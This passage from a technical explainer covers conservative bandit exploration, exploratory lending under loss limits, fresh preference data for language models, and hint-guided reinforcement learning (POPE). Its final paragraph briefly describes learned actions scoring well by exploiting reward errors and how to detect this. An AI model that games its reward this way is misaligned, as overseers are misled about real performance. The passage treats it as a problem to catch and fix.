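If A is the default and α is 1 percent, the required total rises by 0.594 with each request. A request sent to A earns 0.60, so it adds 0.006 to the exploration budget. The learner assumes C earns nothing until results show otherwise, so each trial of C uses 0.594 of that budget. Accumulating that much takes 99 requests to A. C can therefore have one request in 100, and 76 trials take about 7,600 requests.

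This figure is cautious. Once good results raise C's lower confidence bound above zero, the algorithm counts all its trials of C at that higher bound, which frees some of the budget and lets it explore faster.

The next table compares four ways to collect 76 trials of C.

| Method | Requests needed | Loss if C is worth 0.20, as a share of what A would earn |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent, which takes C once in 1,000 requests | 76,000 | 0.07% |
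| Random trials on 1% of requests | 22,800 | 0.2% |
| Conservative bandit with a 1% allowance | 7,600 | 0.7% |
| Take C every time | 76 | 67% |

The trials of C lose the company the same 30 units in every row, but over a shorter or longer period. The company could also stop before 76 trials if the early results were poor.

A simpler approach would be to take the default until the budget covered the largest loss that a learner is likely to make, then explore freely. Wu, Shariff and colleagues show that this multiplies the cost of learning. Their method alternates between saving and exploring, which instead adds a cost roughly proportional to

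number of alternatives ÷ (α × the default's mean reward)

Halving the allowance therefore doubles the added loss. They prove that no method can avoid a loss of about this size in the worst case, although exploration loses much less if the default is nearly the best action. In simulations with a default worth 0.5, one action worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, the method with a 10 percent allowance eventually did almost as well as unrestricted exploration.

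When the budget is too low for a trial, the learner can take the action with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the default, as Wu, Shariff and colleagues recommend in practice. The learner can therefore combine pessimism with exploration, using upper bounds to choose what to test and lower bounds to choose what everyone else receives.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns expected reward and holds with high probability, so actual revenue can still fall below the limit through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards that the learner actually receives. In tasks with many steps, such a limit may be impossible to guarantee, because even the best policy can violate it if chance events go badly (*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

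A limit on the running total also lets a learner accumulate enough unused allowance to take a large loss later. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes how the allowance grows with repeated use of the default. After 100,000 requests with A, a 1 percent allowance would amount to 600 units, enough for about 1,000 worthless trials in a row. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by applying the limit separately to each complete run of a task.

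Neither version controls who bears the loss. A 1 percent loss could mean slightly worse service for everyone or a complete failure for one customer in 100. Exploration tends to produce the second pattern, because each trial affects a particular person. If C fails mainly for older customers, they may bear nearly all of the loss while the company's average stays within the limit.

A limit on average loss is unsuitable when harm is irreversible. Suppose a hospital's usual treatment saves every patient, and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. A rule that lets the average reward fall by 1 percent would permit one avoidable death per 100 patients, and later successes wouldn't make up for it. The hospital needs a rule that forbids dangerous treatments even when the average would stay within the limit. It can still look for evidence in laboratory work or other hospitals' records.

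The calculation for C also assumes that its mean reward can't be below zero. If the mean could be as low as −100, the company would need about 16,800 requests to build up enough margin for a single trial. If there is no known lower limit on an untried action's mean reward, no margin is large enough to make the first trial safe.

### Exploratory decisions about people

A lender that wants repayment data on people it usually rejects has to accept some of them. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, developed a method that does this while limiting the share of loans that fail. In each round, the method separates kinds of applicants with enough recorded outcomes from those without. A trained model makes the decisions for the first group, and a weighted lottery selects a few people from the second. The size of the lottery is

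exploratory loans = ordinary loans × (overall limit − ordinary limit) ÷ (1 − overall limit)

where each limit is the largest acceptable share of failed loans. With an overall limit of 15 percent and an ordinary limit of 7.5 percent, a lender that made 1,000 ordinary loans could add 88 exploratory ones. If all 88 failed along with 75 ordinary loans, the total would be 163 failures out of 1,088, or 15 percent. The lender therefore doesn't need to guess how likely the neglected applicants are to repay.

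The researchers simulated 40 rounds of lending with records of about 251,000 people in California, and counted a person as repaying if their income was above $50,000. A repaid loan earned 200 and a failed one lost 500, so the lender would break even if about 29 percent of loans failed. The next table compares results by race for methods that aimed to approve similar shares of Black and white applicants, and for a model trained on everyone's outcomes without that aim.

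| Method | Revenue per round | Share of loans that failed | Gap in approval among good applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With exploration | 74,100 | 15% | 6 points |
| Without deliberate exploration | 71,100 | 14% | 11 points |
| Model trained on everyone's outcomes | 75,700 | 14% | 12 points |

Exploration brought revenue close to that of a model with complete data and reduced the gap between groups. But the extra revenue is small compared with a standard error of about 12,000. On a second dataset, of 1,000 German borrowers, exploration barely changed revenue and left the gap between men and women at 6 points. Exploration would also be slower in real lending, because borrowers may take years to repay, while the simulation supplied every outcome before the next round.

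The results more strongly support limiting failed loans. In the California simulation, the method from Rateike and colleagues, which has no such limit, lost an average of 17,200 per round. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to many bad loans in the early rounds.

The limit protects the lender's revenue but does much less for borrowers. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a loan can damage the finances and credit score of someone who can't repay it. In the worst case above, that would happen to all 88 people in the lottery. The lender could reduce the harm by starting with small loans or not reporting these defaults to credit agencies.

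Exploratory lending also raises a question of consent. A patient in a drug trial agrees to receive a treatment with uncertain effects, but a loan applicant has not agreed to be a test case just by applying, and may take approval as a sign that the lender expects repayment. A lender could explain that it has little evidence about similar borrowers and let the applicant decide whether to take the loan.

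A lottery is unfair in one way, because two people with identical applications can get different answers. A fixed rule that rejects both is more consistent, but it gives neither a chance and never produces evidence that it was wrong. The method used here only adds approvals, so nobody loses a loan to provide data. It can also select groups in proportion to their share of the neglected applicants, but this helps only groups defined in advance.

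Adjusting old records for fairness can't replace collecting new outcomes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, used past records to recommend ways of contacting patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. They set a separate safety threshold for each racial group, so that about 88 percent of recorded situations in every group counted as safe. But the new policy's estimated value was almost identical to that of a policy that simply imitated past decisions. They ran no new trials and acknowledge that their method can't repair bias in the original data.

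### Combining old records with a few new trials

*Hybrid learning* starts from a log and adds live trials. The company can use the log to choose the most useful trials. A and B already have long records, so it can send all its exploratory requests to C. If C's ten old trials count toward the 76, the company needs only 66 more, which would take 6,600 requests if 1 percent are exploratory. It could collect them with one temporary policy and then retrain.

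*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) combines data in this way, using records from a company's existing strategy to calculate confidence bounds for new choices. But the old and new records must be comparable. If employees used C only for easy requests, or if customers have changed since then, the company could misjudge C by relying on the ten old trials.

Every change to a live system may need testing and approval, so it helps to learn a lot from each one. Yin and colleagues describe exploration with few policy changes as a middle ground between learning only from logged data and updating the policy after every trial.

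A few policy changes can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to open the combination lock, which random choices open about once in a million attempts. With two options at each step, one random attempt in 32 gets through the first five of the 20 steps, so a batch of 200 attempts almost always includes one that does. The next policy can repeat those five choices and act randomly afterward. Continuing this way, four batches, or 800 attempts, open the lock more than 99 percent of the time with only three policy changes.

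### Fresh preference data for language models

Preference training often uses a fixed set of comparisons between answers from an earlier model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies collecting new comparisons in every round instead. The current model writes pairs of answers, an annotator chooses the better one in each pair, and direct preference optimization updates the model.

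Leaving out constants and smaller factors, they find that the number of comparisons needed is

- with fixed data: C ÷ ε²
- with fresh data: the larger of C × ln(R ÷ ε) and R² ÷ ε²

Here C is a coverage coefficient, not the action in the running example. It is larger when the starting model covers the target policy poorly. R is the limit on the distance between the two policies, and ε is the tolerated error. With C at 1,000, R at 3.5 and ε at 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 comparisons for fixed data and about 3,600 for fresh data.

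Fresh data helps because coverage improves during training. The first batch moves the model closer to the target, so its next answers allow more informative comparisons. With fixed data, coverage stays as poor as the starting model's. The proof applies to a simplified model with fixed features and adjustable weights, but fresh data also did better than fixed data in the paper's experiments with language models, and performance improved steadily each round.

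The first batch still needs about C comparisons. If the starting model almost never gives a good answer, C is enormous, and refreshing the data doesn't make that first batch smaller. Kim and colleagues also describe a method in which the number of comparisons doesn't depend on C and only two rounds are needed. Half of its answers come from the current model, and the other half come from a fixed mixture designed to cover the features of possible answers. But finding that mixture requires a separate calculation over the possible answers to every prompt, which would be impractical for free text.

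Kim and colleagues replace the old data with fresh data but keep the original model as the reference policy, because replacing both while keeping the same rewards would eventually make the model always give the highest-rated answer.

The annotator can also become a new source of bias. The theory assumes the annotator's choices reflect the true preferences. If they don't, the model learns the annotator's preferences instead. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on feedback from the same AI annotator can lead to overfitting. A company could therefore replace the habits its model learned from an old dataset with those of the annotator.

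### Why exploration bonuses can fail

An exploration bonus is extra reward for trying something uncertain. In the running example, an upper confidence bound gives C a large bonus because C has few trials. A language model has too many possible answers to count trials of each one, so developers often use an entropy bonus instead, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more possible next tokens.

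Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested this on math problems that the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually found some correct answers for about 6 percent of the problems. Adding an entropy bonus made entropy grow uncontrollably without noticeably increasing the number solved. A higher clipping limit also raised entropy without solving more problems. Rewarding pass@k directly made results worse, and larger values of k made them worse still.

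Extra randomness can make a solution harder to find. Suppose a solution needs one unusual step, which the model takes 1 percent of the time, and 200 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 99 percent. The model finds the solution about once in 750 attempts. If a bonus raises the unusual step to 5 percent but lowers each ordinary token to 95 percent, the model finds it about once in 570,000 attempts. A useful bonus would have to encourage the unusual step without making the ordinary tokens less likely.

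These results don't rule out learning from failure. Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 by training on problems where all eight attempts had failed, but eight failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem. At 95 percent confidence, its success rate could still be as high as about 31 percent, whereas after 128 failures it could be at most about 2 percent.

Adding easier problems didn't help much either. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, it sped up early progress on the hard problems, but performance then leveled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. The researchers attribute this to interference, where training concentrates on problems that already earn reward and the resulting changes can hold back progress on the others.

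### Guidance from a teacher

When a model never solves a problem, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) gives it the opening of a human-written solution and has it finish the rest. POPE uses the shortest opening found to produce at least one success, then trains the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints. The model learns from its own attempts to continue rather than copying the human text.

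With hints, about 13 percent more of the hard problems became solvable within eight attempts than in the runs that added easier problems. On outside mathematics tests, the trained model scored up to 58 percent on one attempt and 83 percent within 16 attempts, compared with 48 and 77 percent for the original model. The comparison with the original model doesn't separate the effect of hints from the effect of the rest of the training.

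To see why training with hints also helped the model solve problems without them, Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat or rework any part of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them. Revisiting the early steps seems to help the model learn to reach a promising position by itself.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses complete worked solutions instead of hints. In each of three rounds, the researchers count how many attempts the model needs to solve each problem, up to 256. They select ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve within 256. A teacher supplies solutions to these 20 problems, and the model learns to imitate them before going through ordinary reinforcement learning.

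Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Each model used only 60 worked solutions, but finding the right problems took up to 768 attempts per problem in each round because the researchers repeated the search three times. They also adjusted the difficulty of the later training problems, so the gain may not come from the teacher alone.

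A model that learns from a teacher can also pick up the teacher's habits. After training with POPE, the model's solution to one problem contained ideas from the human hint even when it no longer saw the hint. The researchers wanted this, but the model would pick up a clumsy or needlessly narrow approach in the same way. A program that checks only final answers would accept such an approach as long as it worked. Using several teachers helps only if they solve problems differently.

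### Signs that the new evidence is helping

The number of trials of each rare action is a better measure of progress than the size of the log. If 22,800 requests should have produced about 76 trials of C and the log contains only 40, the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance. A safety filter or an employee may be blocking the trials. The company should also count trials separately for each important situation, because 76 trials of C on easy requests provide little evidence about difficult ones.

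Results by group show who benefits from exploration and who is made worse off by it, and they can also reveal where evidence is missing. If 70 of the 76 trials involved one group and six involved another, the lower bound for the second group would still include a deduction of 0.58. C could look excellent overall even though its effect on the second group was almost unknown.

Developers of language models can compare pass@1 and pass@k on the same problems before and after training. If pass@k falls, training is probably removing rare solutions faster than it adds new ones. When the training includes hints, developers should test without them, since success with hints can improve while success without them gets worse.

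If reward rises but independent ratings don't, the new actions may be scoring well because of errors in the reward rather than because they are better. The company can check this with ratings from people who don't know which version they are rating, or with a measure of results that wasn't used in training. If these checks confirm the problem, the company should stop expanding the trials and correct the reward.
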